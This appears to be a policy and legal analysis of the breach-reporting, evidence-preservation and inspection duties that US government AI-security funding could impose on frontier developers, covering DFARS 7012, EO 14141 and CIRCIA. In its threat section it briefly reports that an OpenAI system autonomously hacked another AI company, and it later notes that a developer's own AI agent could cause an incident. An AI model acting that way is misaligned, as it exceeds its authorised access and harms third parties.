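# Breach reporting and facility inspection duties attached to government-funded AI security

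## Why public money for AI security brings reporting and inspection duties

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold assets that criminals, competitors and foreign states would like to copy. Governments have begun to help protect those assets. When a government pays for security or supplies it, the terms usually require the recipient to report breaches within a set time, hand over evidence and admit inspectors. American defence contractors already have such duties, including a Pentagon requirement to report breaches within 72 hours. If governments fund frontier AI security on a large scale, they will probably borrow from existing rules. It is much less clear how far those rules would let officials follow a model's development, rather than only learn of problems after they had occurred.

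### What needs protecting, and from whom

A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training. Because the weights are files, a company can keep them in a few places and guard those places well.

The techniques and design knowledge behind a model are harder to guard. They sit in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways of attacking such knowledge. The third asset is the training cluster, the mass of linked chips used to train the model, where an intruder could sabotage the work as well as steal it.

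American officials worry most about China. In testimony on Chinese cyber theft, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of many ways the Chinese Communist Party acquires US technology, along with buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones. One way to extract them is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. In September, Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued a warning about distillation.

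Distillation needs no break-in, because the attacker can be a paying customer who asks the model many questions. Tighter security around the weights does not prevent this, and a duty to report intrusions might not apply to it. Intrusions can also come from an AI company's own systems. In July 2026, an OpenAI system hacked another AI company on its own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

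### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024). Each of the five levels is defined by the kind of attacker the defences would probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professionals who take whatever is easy. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 stops the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 stops such a state even when it has made the developer its top priority. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the researchers identified 38 lines of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

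Any estimate of where developers stand on this scale in late 2026 is partly guesswork, because nobody states the labs' actual levels in public, as *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out. SL5 is almost certainly out of reach for now. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026, and it describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. There is also some evidence of weakness at much lower levels. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points to a break-in at OpenAI in July, when Hacktron, a small security startup rather than a state, took control of two employee accounts. The break-in is better evidence of how a developer guards its staff accounts than of how it guards its most sensitive files, such as model weights.

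### Why a company might not pay for the top level

A company whose model weights are stolen loses some of its lead and revenue, but other people bear the rest of the damage if a hostile state or criminal group uses the model. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend much less on security than would be best for the country. Strong security also slows research, because every restriction on access to the weights hinders the researchers who work with them, and a developer that accepts this delay alone falls behind its competitors.

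Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) make the usual case for public help in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that Washington should treat AI labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, the highest.

Even a rich developer could not buy everything it would need to defend against a state attacker. Intelligence agencies know which foreign units are targeting whom, and the government holds records that help it vet staff. An agency that shares secrets will want to know that the recipient can keep them, and this affects the duties attached to the support.

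### Four ways for a government to pay

The most familiar way for a government to fund AI security is a contract. It buys something, perhaps use of the model itself, writes security terms into the purchase, and pays for the security through the price. It can also offer a grant or a tax credit towards the developer's own security spending. Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to launch similar support for qualifying data-centre projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, although its purpose was to get data centres built rather than to make them secure.

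The government can also supply services free of charge. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. It lists what the partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses
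- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

Lastly, the government can offer a secure site, either land for a developer to build on or a finished facility. The same memorandum calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities, but these are meant to serve the national security agencies, not developers' own training runs.

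No US programme appears to pay frontier developers in cash for security in 2026. NSPM-11 comes nearest, but it offers help in kind, which agencies must fund from the budgets Congress gives them. It also provides for a classified annex, so the public text may not include all of its provisions. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October is a body for coordinating the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

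Some of the four forms bring more duties than others. A contract can include almost any term that both sides accept. A tax credit normally leads to an audit of the spending, which shows what a company bought but little about whether it works. Free services may come with no formal duty, and NSPM-11 sets no reporting deadline for its partnerships. A secure site gives the government the most leverage because, as landlord, it can set conditions on entry and on everything that happens inside.

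There are two reasons to expect the free services to acquire duties too. First, threat intelligence works best as an exchange, because the agency can warn other developers about a breach only if somebody reports it. Second, the agency is likely to work with AI developers much as it already works with other companies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* identifies the NSA's AI Security Center as the office responsible for building the partnerships, and that office is part of a larger centre that already works with defence contractors. Developers are asking for something similar. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, who wants to "plug into the structures that government already uses for cyber defense". Those structures have their own reporting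 rules.

### Contracts and statutes, reports and inspections

A contractual duty binds only the company that signed the contract, and it applies only to the systems that the contract covers (the "covered systems"). A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the money. For a company that signs, the main sanction is losing the government's business, which can be severe. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with its policies, and it limits waivers to a year.

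A statutory duty binds every company the statute describes, whether or not it takes public money. Executive orders and presidential memoranda, by contrast, mostly instruct government agencies. Orders of the kind discussed here apply to a developer only when an agency writes the instruction into a contract or lease.

A company can report only the breaches it notices, and it decides how to describe them. Inspections let officials or approved assessors check the company's security themselves, so they may find a weakness before a thief does.

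Either can happen on a schedule or only after an incident. Routine visibility means information about model development that reaches a government regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Event-driven visibility means information that arrives only because an incident triggered a duty to report. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Report | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A yearly statement of who can reach the weights | An assessment before a data centre may hold protected information |
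| Event-driven | A notice to the Pentagon within 72 hours of a breach | Investigators' examination of disk images and logs after a breach |

An inspector who checks how a model's weights are protected has to learn where they are and who can copy them, but doesn't need to learn what the model can do. A government could therefore inspect a training site every month and know its doors, badges and firewalls well, yet know little about the capabilities of the models trained there.

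### What a government might want to know

"Visibility into model development" covers at least six separate things:

1. That a training run exists: when it started, where it is, and when it should end.
2. Its computing scale, meaning how many chips it uses and for how long. This is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.
3. The data that goes into it.
4. The weights and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during the run. A government might want to know where they are, or might want a copy.
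5. Capability and safety results: what tests show that the model can do, and how it behaves.
6. Internal use of the model, for instance to write the code for its successor, before any release or without one.

Security rules apply most directly to the fourth item, the weights, because those are what a thief wants. The first two items are hard to hide from anyone who supplies the building or the power. But a government could run a very good anti-theft programme without learning about the data, the test results or the internal use.

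How much a particular duty would reveal depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What triggers the duty?
2. What does the developer hand over?
3. Who may use the information, and for what? Some laws contain a use limit, such as a ban on using a report to regulate the company that made it.
4. What would the information reveal about a training run?

### A precedent: Executive Order 14141

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration set out terms of this kind for frontier developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each on federal land, which private companies would lease to build data centres capable of training models at or near the state of the art. The government offered land and help with permits, not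 money. Lessees were to pay fair market value for the land and cover all costs, including those of the agencies' environmental reviews.

The first reporting duty came with the application. Every applicant was to submit a plan of the training work it proposed for the site and a plan of its security measures, including rules on access for staff and materials. Even a losing bidder would have told the government something about its future training runs.

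The second trigger was the lease. To the extent that the law and the national interest allowed, its terms were to require the company to:

- follow government-chosen standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which expressly covered model weights
- sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's model-testing body, to facilitate joint research and evaluations of models
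- report on its investors, and limit the involvement of any person to whom the Secretaries objected on security grounds
- work with the government on "regularly recurring assessments" of what its models meant for national security
- offer the government access to the models for national security purposes, on terms no worse than market rates

These terms mostly provided for routine visibility. None set a deadline for reporting a breach or gave inspectors a right of entry. Such duties could have come only from the security standards, which the Commerce Department had yet to identify. The evaluations, however, were to cover any model a company developed, ran or stored at the site, which on its face includes models it never released.

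The lease terms would have covered only some of the six items. The training plans would have shown that runs were coming, and the construction plans would have shown roughly how large they would be. The evaluations would have produced capability and safety results. The security standards protected the weights but did not require a company to hand them over. No term required developers to disclose their training data or how they used their models internally. The order said the evaluations were for assessing national security and other significant risks, but the lease terms set no limit on the use of the information.

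Developers had little time to react to any of this. The Secretaries were due to announce the winning proposals by 30 June 2025, and President Trump revoked the order on 23 July through the same Executive Order 14318 that offered financial support for data centres. The US Code note in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records the revocation. The terms are therefore good evidence of what one administration wanted to ask for, but we can infer little from them about what developers would have signed. The size of a subsidy is also evidently a poor guide to how much a government will ask to see. The revoked order required companies to cover their own costs and attached extensive conditions, while NSPM-11, the 2026 memorandum, offers free help and, in its public text, requires almost nothing in return.

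## The Pentagon's 72-hour breach reporting rule for contractors

The data-centre order that President Trump revoked in 2025 set no deadline for reporting a breach. Defence contractors have a deadline under clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the general federal purchasing rules. Officials who wanted a deadline for AI developers would probably start from this clause. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), mainly requires contractors to protect certain unclassified information to a government standard and to report within 72 hours of discovering an incident that affects that information or the systems holding it.

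In February 2026, the Pentagon moved the rules surrounding clause 7012 to a new part of the DFARS, but the clause kept its number and duties, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. In July, the Pentagon suspended a plan to require contractors to have their security certified by outside assessors, but a contracting notice from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, kept the clause's security requirements in force.

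### From discovery to damage assessment

The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system or its information, or that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on either. Several companies asked the Pentagon to delete "or potentially" because they thought the phrase would create a lot of work for little benefit. The Department of Defense's *Network Penetration Reporting and Contracting for Cloud Services* (2016), the notice that made the rule final, records the request, and the words are still in the clause.

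A spy, a criminal or a developer's own AI agent could cause a reportable incident, since the definition does not depend on who acted. But the action must be taken through a network, which excludes an employee photographing a screen. Distillation uses a network, but it arguably has no adverse effect on the system.

Once a contractor discovers an incident that affects a covered system, the clause sets out this sequence:

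1. The contractor looks for evidence that someone reached protected information, and identifies the computers, data and user accounts involved. The search extends to other systems on its networks that the intruder may have entered.
2. Within 72 hours of the discovery, it files a report through DIBNet, a Pentagon website.
3. If it finds and isolates malicious software, it sends a sample to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which also receives the reports.
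4. It preserves an image, meaning a complete copy of the stored data, of every system it knows the incident affected. It also keeps relevant monitoring data and packet captures, which are recordings of network traffic. All of this must last at least 90 days from the report.
5. If the Pentagon asks, the contractor gives it access to any further information or equipment that a forensic analysis needs.
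6. If the Pentagon decides to assess the damage, the contractor hands over the relevant material it has preserved.

The Pentagon therefore gets a report for each breach, but it gets images, traffic recordings and equipment only when it asks for them. A contractor could file its report and keep the copies for three months without hearing from the Pentagon again.

Companies objected in 2016 that three days was too short to investigate and confirm an incident. The Pentagon replied that they should report whatever they knew by then and send the rest later. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) forwards the report to the contracting officer, who manages the contract. The reporting form has fields for the type of compromise, the attacker's technique and a narrative of what happened. An AI developer might mention that the intruder entered servers during a training run, but those fields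 do not require it.

A contractor must also put the same clause into any subcontract that will involve protected information. Subcontractors report each incident directly to the Pentagon and need only give the company that hired them its reference number.

Cloud providers matter more for AI because developers rent much of their computing power. A contractor that keeps protected information with an outside cloud company must make sure the provider meets the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate, the government's middle level of cloud security. The provider must also follow the steps above, from reporting to damage assessment.

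A different clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, applies when a company runs a cloud service for the Pentagon. In its 2016 notice, the Department of Defense said such a company must give officials physical access to any facility holding government data, for audits, inspections and similar purposes. The department also expects the company to report any incident on infrastructure that the Pentagon shares with other customers. A developer that hosted a model for the Pentagon in its own data centre might therefore have to admit inspectors, which clause 7012 alone would not require unless an incident had occurred.

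### Which systems the clause covers

Most of a contractor's business can fall outside the clause. A covered system is an unclassified system that the contractor owns, or that is run by or for the contractor, and that processes, stores or transmits "covered defense information". Information must meet two tests to qualify as covered defense information.

To meet the first test, the information must be controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but must be protected under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The National Archives keeps a registry of CUI categories. One of them, controlled technical information, covers technical material that has a military or space application and whose release the government restricts.

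The second test is whether the information is linked to the contract. Either the Pentagon supplied it and identified it in the contract, or the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it in support of the work.

The reporting duty also covers contractors that provide "operationally critical support", meaning supplies or services that the government has designated as critical to transport or logistics in a military operation. These contractors must report an incident that affects their ability to deliver that support, even if no protected information is involved. A model that planned military supply routes might conceivably qualify, but an ordinary frontier training run would not.

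Three exclusions matter for AI developers. The clause does not cover classified systems, because other rules govern them, or fundamental research, which by definition involves no covered defense information. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* also instructs contracting officers to leave the clause out of purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf items, so a developer that sells the Pentagon the same subscription it sells to everyone else may not have the clause in its contract.

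### Weights, training data and source code

The clause's definitions do not mention model weights, but its list of technical information includes data sets, research and engineering data, and source code, and a lawyer could argue that weights are similar enough to be included. It would probably be harder to show that a law or policy requires the developer to protect them. For a general-purpose commercial model, there is probably no such requirement at present, even when the Pentagon uses the model.

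| Material | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general-purpose commercial model | Probably not | No CUI category clearly applies |
| Weights adapted to a military task with controlled data | Probably | They have a military application, and the Pentagon would probably restrict their release |
| Training data that the Pentagon supplied and marked as CUI | Yes | It passes both tests |
| Text gathered from the public web | Almost certainly not | Controlled technical information excludes lawfully public material |
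| Source code for a developer's ordinary training software | Probably not | It is in the same position as the commercial weights |
| Source code written for a weapons project | Probably | The definition of technical information names source code |

These are readings of the text, and I know of no published ruling that applies the clause to a frontier model.

In 2016, one company asked the Pentagon to narrow its definition of protected information by excluding any of a contractor's own information that the contractor never delivers to the government. The Pentagon did not adopt the exclusion and said that contractors share the job of recognising protected information that they develop during the work.

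Export-controlled information is a CUI category, but the Pentagon said in 2016 that the clause covers it only in connection with Pentagon work. If the government placed a model's weights under export control, this contract test could cover the copy that served the Pentagon but not an identical copy that served the public, even though a thief would gain the same thing from either.

If a foreign state stole the weights of a Pentagon contractor's best commercial AI model, the contractor would not have to report the theft under clause 7012 unless the breach affected a covered system.

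### If a funding agreement names the weights

An agency that paid to protect frontier models would presumably care most about those commercial weights, so it would have to add them to the clause rather than copy it unchanged. Calling them CUI in the contract might not be enough, since a CUI category needs a basis in law, regulation or government-wide policy. It would be safer for both sides to agree in the contract to treat the weights as covered, whatever their status elsewhere.

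That sentence would make every system that stored, processed or transmitted the weights a covered system, including the training cluster, the servers that run the finished model for customers, and any researcher's machine that holds a copy. The security standard would apply to all of them unless the agreement provided otherwise, and so would the duty to report potentially adverse incidents. A developer would have a strong reason to keep the weights in fewer places, which is good security practice anyway.

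Naming the weights would produce more reports, and reports closer to the training run, but the government's visibility would still be event-driven.

### Awards outside the purchasing rules

The Pentagon did not use ordinary procurement contracts for its largest early deals with frontier developers. It announced its June 2025 award to OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, and Anthropic described its July award the same way. Google and xAI received awards of the same size that month, probably in the same form. Congress allows these agreements so that the Pentagon can work with companies that the usual purchasing rules would deter.

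DFARS clauses go into procurement contracts, so clause 7012 did not apply to these awards automatically. The parties could have included it or negotiated a weaker or stronger requirement, but the full agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they did either.

The form of the agreement may matter less than it seems, because Part 236 of Title 32 contains a nearly identical reporting duty outside the purchasing rules, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Part 236 is meant to cover all kinds of Pentagon agreements, including other transactions, if the company holds covered defense information. But commercial weights would probably fall outside its definition of that information too.

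### What investigators could find on a training cluster

Disk images could show far more than an incident report. A training cluster's storage may hold checkpoints, training code, some of the training data, test results, and logs of the run's progress. Its configuration files may show how many chips the run uses and how large the model is. With the right images, an investigator could learn nearly everything a government might want to know about a run, and could leave with a working copy of the model. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

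Imaging the whole cluster would be harder, since its storage could be thousands of times larger and copying it might interrupt the run. The clause requires images only of systems the contractor knows were affected, but these can include systems that hold no protected information. The contractor must review other machines on its networks that the intruder may have entered, and preserve images of any it identifies as affected. If Pentagon work and a commercial training run shared a network, a break-in that began in the Pentagon work could therefore require images of systems used for the training run. Separate networks would keep most investigations away from the cluster.

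The law also limits what investigators can demand. The U.S. Code's *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems*, section 391 of Title 10, requires contractors to provide access only so that officials can determine whether information created by or for the Pentagon was stolen, and what was taken. The U.S. Code's *Reporting on penetrations of networks and information systems of certain contractors* (2023), section 393, has the same limit. Under this limit, an investigator could search a cluster for stolen Pentagon files but would have no obvious reason to study the developer's own model.

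The clause itself does not repeat the limit. Companies asked the Pentagon to add it in 2016, and the Pentagon answered that the existing wording, which allows access "necessary to conduct a forensic analysis", was sufficient. The statutory limit also might not protect a frontier developer, because section 391 covers only contractors that the Pentagon has designated as operationally critical, and section 393 covers only those with clearance to handle classified information. The Pentagon's 2016 reply suggests that it applies the limit to all contractors, but a developer negotiating a funding agreement would do well to get that in writing.

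### What the government may do with the information

Paragraphs (h) to (j) of the clause govern how the government handles contractors' information. Paragraph (h) requires the government to guard against unauthorised use or release of a contractor's proprietary information, and to release no more of it than the purpose requires. Contractors are supposed to mark such information as far as practicable. In 2016 one company pointed out that nobody can mark every file in a disk image, and the Pentagon replied that it would protect proprietary material in preserved media from unauthorised access.

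Paragraph (i) deals with information that the contractor did not create for the Pentagon, such as its own source code. The Pentagon may release this outside the department:

- to organisations whose missions it may affect
- to those that may help diagnose, detect or mitigate cyber incidents
- to government bodies that conduct counterintelligence or law enforcement investigations
- for national security purposes, including cyber defence
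- to support contractors working for the government, who must accept limits on how they use it

Paragraph (j), which covers information created by or for the Pentagon, is looser. It allows release outside the Pentagon for all of these reasons and for "any other lawful Government purpose or activity", subject to other legal restrictions. The incident report falls under this paragraph because the clause treats it as information created for the Pentagon, even though the contractor writes it. Details of a training run would therefore have less protection in a developer's report than if investigators had found them on a disk.

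Even the narrower list is broad enough that an agency assessing AI models for dangerous capabilities could plausibly request a developer's test results on national security grounds. Both paragraphs also cover only release outside the Pentagon. Inside it, the clause forbids "unauthorized" use but doesn't define the term. The clause also doesn't ban using a report to regulate the company that filed it, whereas the critical-infrastructure law CIRCIA does in some circumstances.

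Until 2015, the law behind section 393 barred the Pentagon from releasing a contractor's own information outside the department without the contractor's approval. Congress replaced that approval requirement with a list of permitted recipients and purposes. During the 2016 rulemaking, one company asked the Pentagon to rule out law enforcement use and several wanted the older, tighter terms back, but the Pentagon agreed to neither.

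Sections 391 and 393 still restrict sharing to purposes like the first four on the list, with no catch-all for other lawful purposes. For the contractors they protect, this restriction should also narrow paragraph (j). Both sections also protect those contractors from lawsuits over their compliance, except in cases of wilful misconduct. A developer outside the two groups must still report but lacks this protection from lawsuits. For everyone, though, the Department of Defense's instructions provide that an incident report is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security.

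Which paragraph applies could also depend on what the government pays for. If it funds only the security, the weights remain the developer's own information and paragraph (i) applies. If it pays for the training, officials could argue that the developer created the weights for the Pentagon. That would bring them under paragraph (j) and give investigators a reason to look for them under the forensic test. An agreement that names the weights as covered should specify whether they are the developer's own information or were created for the Pentagon.

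### How well contractors have complied

The best evidence on compliance is four years old. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a sample of the mandatory reports from 2015 to 2021. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* estimated that contractors sent 51% of the reports more than four days after discovery, and 20% more than 20 days after. GAO used a four-day cutoff instead of 72 hours because the records did not give the hour of discovery.

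Many reports also contained little information. In about 55% of them, the contractor did not know whether the attack had succeeded. In 21%, it did not know whether the incident had affected protected information, and roughly a fifth did not make clear whether any Pentagon programme was involved. Each of these figures could be off by up to eight percentage points. Only about 11% of reports included a follow-up.

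DC3 officials gave the auditors several explanations. They thought it unrealistic to expect a company to have all the required information within three days, and said they generally valued complete reports over fast ones. They also could not enforce the deadline, because that was the contracting officer's job. Some companies started the clock only after an internal review confirmed the incident, which could take weeks. When Russian intelligence planted malicious code in SolarWinds software, several contractors found the code on their systems but did not report it because they had not seen it run or take data.

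An AI developer that found an intruder's tools near the model weights but no sign of copying might likewise decide, in good faith, that nothing reportable had happened yet. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to encourage better reports, but the 2024 text of the clause still does not define "discovery".

No later audit of comparable depth seems to be public. In January 2026 the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing*, a supplement to Federal Register document 2025-24248, estimated 1,971 respondents and 16,223 responses a year. The second figure is a forecast of paperwork under several clauses, including bidders' explanations of why they want to depart from a security requirement, so it is not a count of breaches. The average response takes 0.42 hours, or about 25 minutes, which would be short for a breach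 report.

Other figures suggest far fewer incidents. GAO counted just over 1,500 mandatory reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021, or roughly 240 a year. In *DoD's Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), the Department of Defense expected 555 responses a year from 111 companies, at two hours each. Neither figure shows how many incidents contractors missed or chose not to report.

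### Proposals for the rest of the government

Civilian agencies have no equivalent of clause 7012 that covers all their contracts. In October 2023 the FAR Council, which writes the government's general purchasing rules, proposed one that was stricter in most respects. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) would give contractors eight hours to file a first report and require updates every 72 hours. After an incident, CISA, the FBI and the contracting agency would get full access to the relevant information, systems and staff. This is much broader than the Pentagon's right of access, which covers what a forensic analysis needs.

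The proposal would also cover more companies than the Pentagon's rule. It would apply to contracts that include information and communications technology, and the council estimated that about 75% of contractors have such contracts, according to *FAR Council Proposes Pair of Major Cybersecurity Rules for Government Contracts*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Commercial off-the-shelf products are not exempt, so a developer that sold an agency ordinary subscriptions to its model could be subject to this rule but not the Pentagon's.

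Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026) reports that the government's latest agenda listed the eight-hour rule at the final stage, with a target of September 2026. The final text did not appear to be out by early December, and it may differ from the proposal.

A second proposal, on how contractors in general must protect CUI, has moved in the other direction. Its January 2025 draft also had an eight-hour deadline, but the June 2026 version allows 72 hours and no longer covers merely suspected incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). This version still requires contractors to preserve images for 90 days, and it exempts off-the-shelf products. Agencies would also have to list the CUI in each contract on a standard form. If an agency had a legal basis for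 treating model weights as CUI, it could list them there, and the developer would know from the start which files the duty covered.

Lawyers expect the rule as early as the end of 2026, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). The Aerospace Industries Association still wants 30 days instead of 72 hours, and the Chamber of Commerce still objects that contractors would have to report to separate agency contacts instead of one central office. An industry source told Starks that the 72-hour figure was largely a policy decision reached through long talks between government and business, and was not based on any study of what works best.

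## The critical-infrastructure reporting law, CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, whether or not they take public money. It sets the same 72-hour deadline as the purchasing rules but covers a much larger group, since those rules apply only to companies that do business with the government. The Act also limits what officials may do with the reports much more tightly than the Pentagon's clause does.

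Before CIRCIA, CISA relied mostly on companies to report incidents voluntarily. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* traces the law to the SolarWinds hack and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, which raised concerns that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major incidents.

### A rule still under review

The reporting duties take effect only when CISA issues a final rule, and it has repeatedly missed its dates. In April 2024 it published a proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, and the law gave it until October 2025 to issue the final rule. Inside Privacy's *CISA announces town halls to gather input on CIRCIA proposed rule* reports a delay to at least May 2026. A funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security then delayed the town halls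 on the proposal until June, and in July the government set a new target of September.

CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October for a review that can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 10 November, and it did not appear to be out by early December. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

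The draft is not public, so nobody outside government knows how much CISA changed after hearing from industry, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), three lawyers who followed the June town halls, expected few substantial changes. They found in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that CISA asked speakers for precise wording but committed itself to almost nothing. The statute already fixes the deadlines, the main protections and CISA's enforcement powers. The 2024 proposal is the best guide to who must report and what they must include until the final text appears.

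### Reports, preserved data and subpoenas

*Domestic Security*, the U.S. Code title that contains CIRCIA, gives a covered company 72 hours to report a covered incident after it "reasonably believes" one has occurred. CISA may not set an earlier deadline. A covered company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to require a report otherwise. A covered company must also promptly report substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

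The statute requires companies to preserve relevant data but leaves the details to the rule. CISA proposed that they keep it for at least two years after the last required report, compared with 90 days under the Pentagon's clause. The data includes logs, network traffic, captures of computer memory, forensic images, and any investigators' reports. A forensic image of a server that held model weights contains another copy of the weights, which an AI developer would have to guard for those two years.

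The Pentagon can ask for images after any reported incident. CISA can compel a company to hand over information only if it suspects that the company failed to report, and it has to proceed in stages:

1. CISA needs a reason to believe that the company had a covered incident or paid a ransom without reporting it. A news story could be enough. It then sends the company a request for information.
2. If 72 hours pass without an adequate answer, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, a power that the director cannot delegate.
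3. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can take it to court, and a judge can punish continued refusal as contempt.

The statute sets no fine for a late report, although under the proposal CISA could also refer a company to the officials who bar firms from government contracts. CIRCIA gives CISA no right to enter a company's premises. The preserved images might therefore go unexamined for two years unless the company shared them or investigators obtained them under another law.

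### Whether a frontier developer would be covered

CIRCIA applies to companies in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including information technology. Under the proposal, a company in these sectors would have to report if it were too large to count as a small business or met any one of a list of criteria that apply regardless of size. Cybersecurity Dive put the number of organisations that would have to report at about 316,000.

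The size limit varies by industry. For software publishers it was $47 million in revenue under the 2024 standards, according to the law firm Venable (2024). The leading frontier developers earn many times that, and they would struggle to argue that they are outside the information technology sector. But a new lab with few staff and no product might count as small even if it were training a very capable model.

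Three of the other criteria could apply to a developer of any size:

- It knowingly provides information technology to the federal government. Selling an agency access to a model would probably be enough.
- It sells, licenses or maintains software with certain sensitive features, such as privileged access to computing resources. AI agents that run commands on a customer's machines would often fit this description.
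- It is a contractor that must already report incidents under the Pentagon's clause.

Many speakers at the June town halls wanted CISA to drop the size test. CISA's own list of topics included whether such a test was appropriate at all, according to Mondaq's *CISA announces new CIRCIA town halls focused on scope and burden*. Without the test, a developer that supplied any federal agency would still have to report under the proposal's other criteria. Dropping the test would matter most for a lab that used its models only internally.

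A security grant would not by itself bring a developer under CIRCIA, because none of the criteria that could apply to a developer depends on receiving a grant or subsidy.

Once a company is covered, the reporting duty extends to all its systems. Fein and colleagues point out that an incident can be reportable even if the affected systems and data are not critical infrastructure. The law would therefore cover a developer's training cluster whether or not model weights are controlled information. Under the Pentagon's clause, most thefts of commercial weights need a report only if the weights are controlled information.

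### Whether stolen weights would be a "substantial" incident

CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident is narrower than the Pentagon's in that it requires actual harm. The U.S. Code excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" endangers a system or its information, whereas the Pentagon's clause includes potentially adverse effects. A developer that stopped an intruder before they got into anything important might therefore have to report to the Pentagon but not to CISA.

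The incident must also be substantial. The proposal lists four outcomes, any one of which would be enough:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems
- disruption of the company's business or its delivery of goods and services
- unauthorised access to a system or to nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or the supply chain

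Copying weights leaves the original files in place and the business running, so a theft would usually qualify as a reportable incident only because of the loss of confidentiality or how the thief got in. The second test is easier to meet. If the thief got in through a compromised cloud provider, any unauthorised access to nonpublic information would count, and the developer wouldn't have to judge whether the loss was substantial.

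If the thief used an employee's stolen password instead, the developer would have to make that judgement. The statute requires CISA to consider the type, volume and sensitivity of the data when it defines a covered incident, and few files are more sensitive than a frontier model's weights. The theft of a complete set would very probably count, though a reluctant company could argue that one set of files had left an otherwise secure network. It is less clear that an incident would count if the intruder only read a few pages of design notes, even if those pages were very valuable to a competitor.

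Some other events that worry AI developers fit the definitions less neatly:

| Event | Reportable under the proposal? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights to a portable drive | Probably | The definition does not require an attack through a network, but the employee must have acted "without lawful authority" |
| An intruder corrupts a training run | Probably | The run loses integrity, and the damage may disrupt the business |
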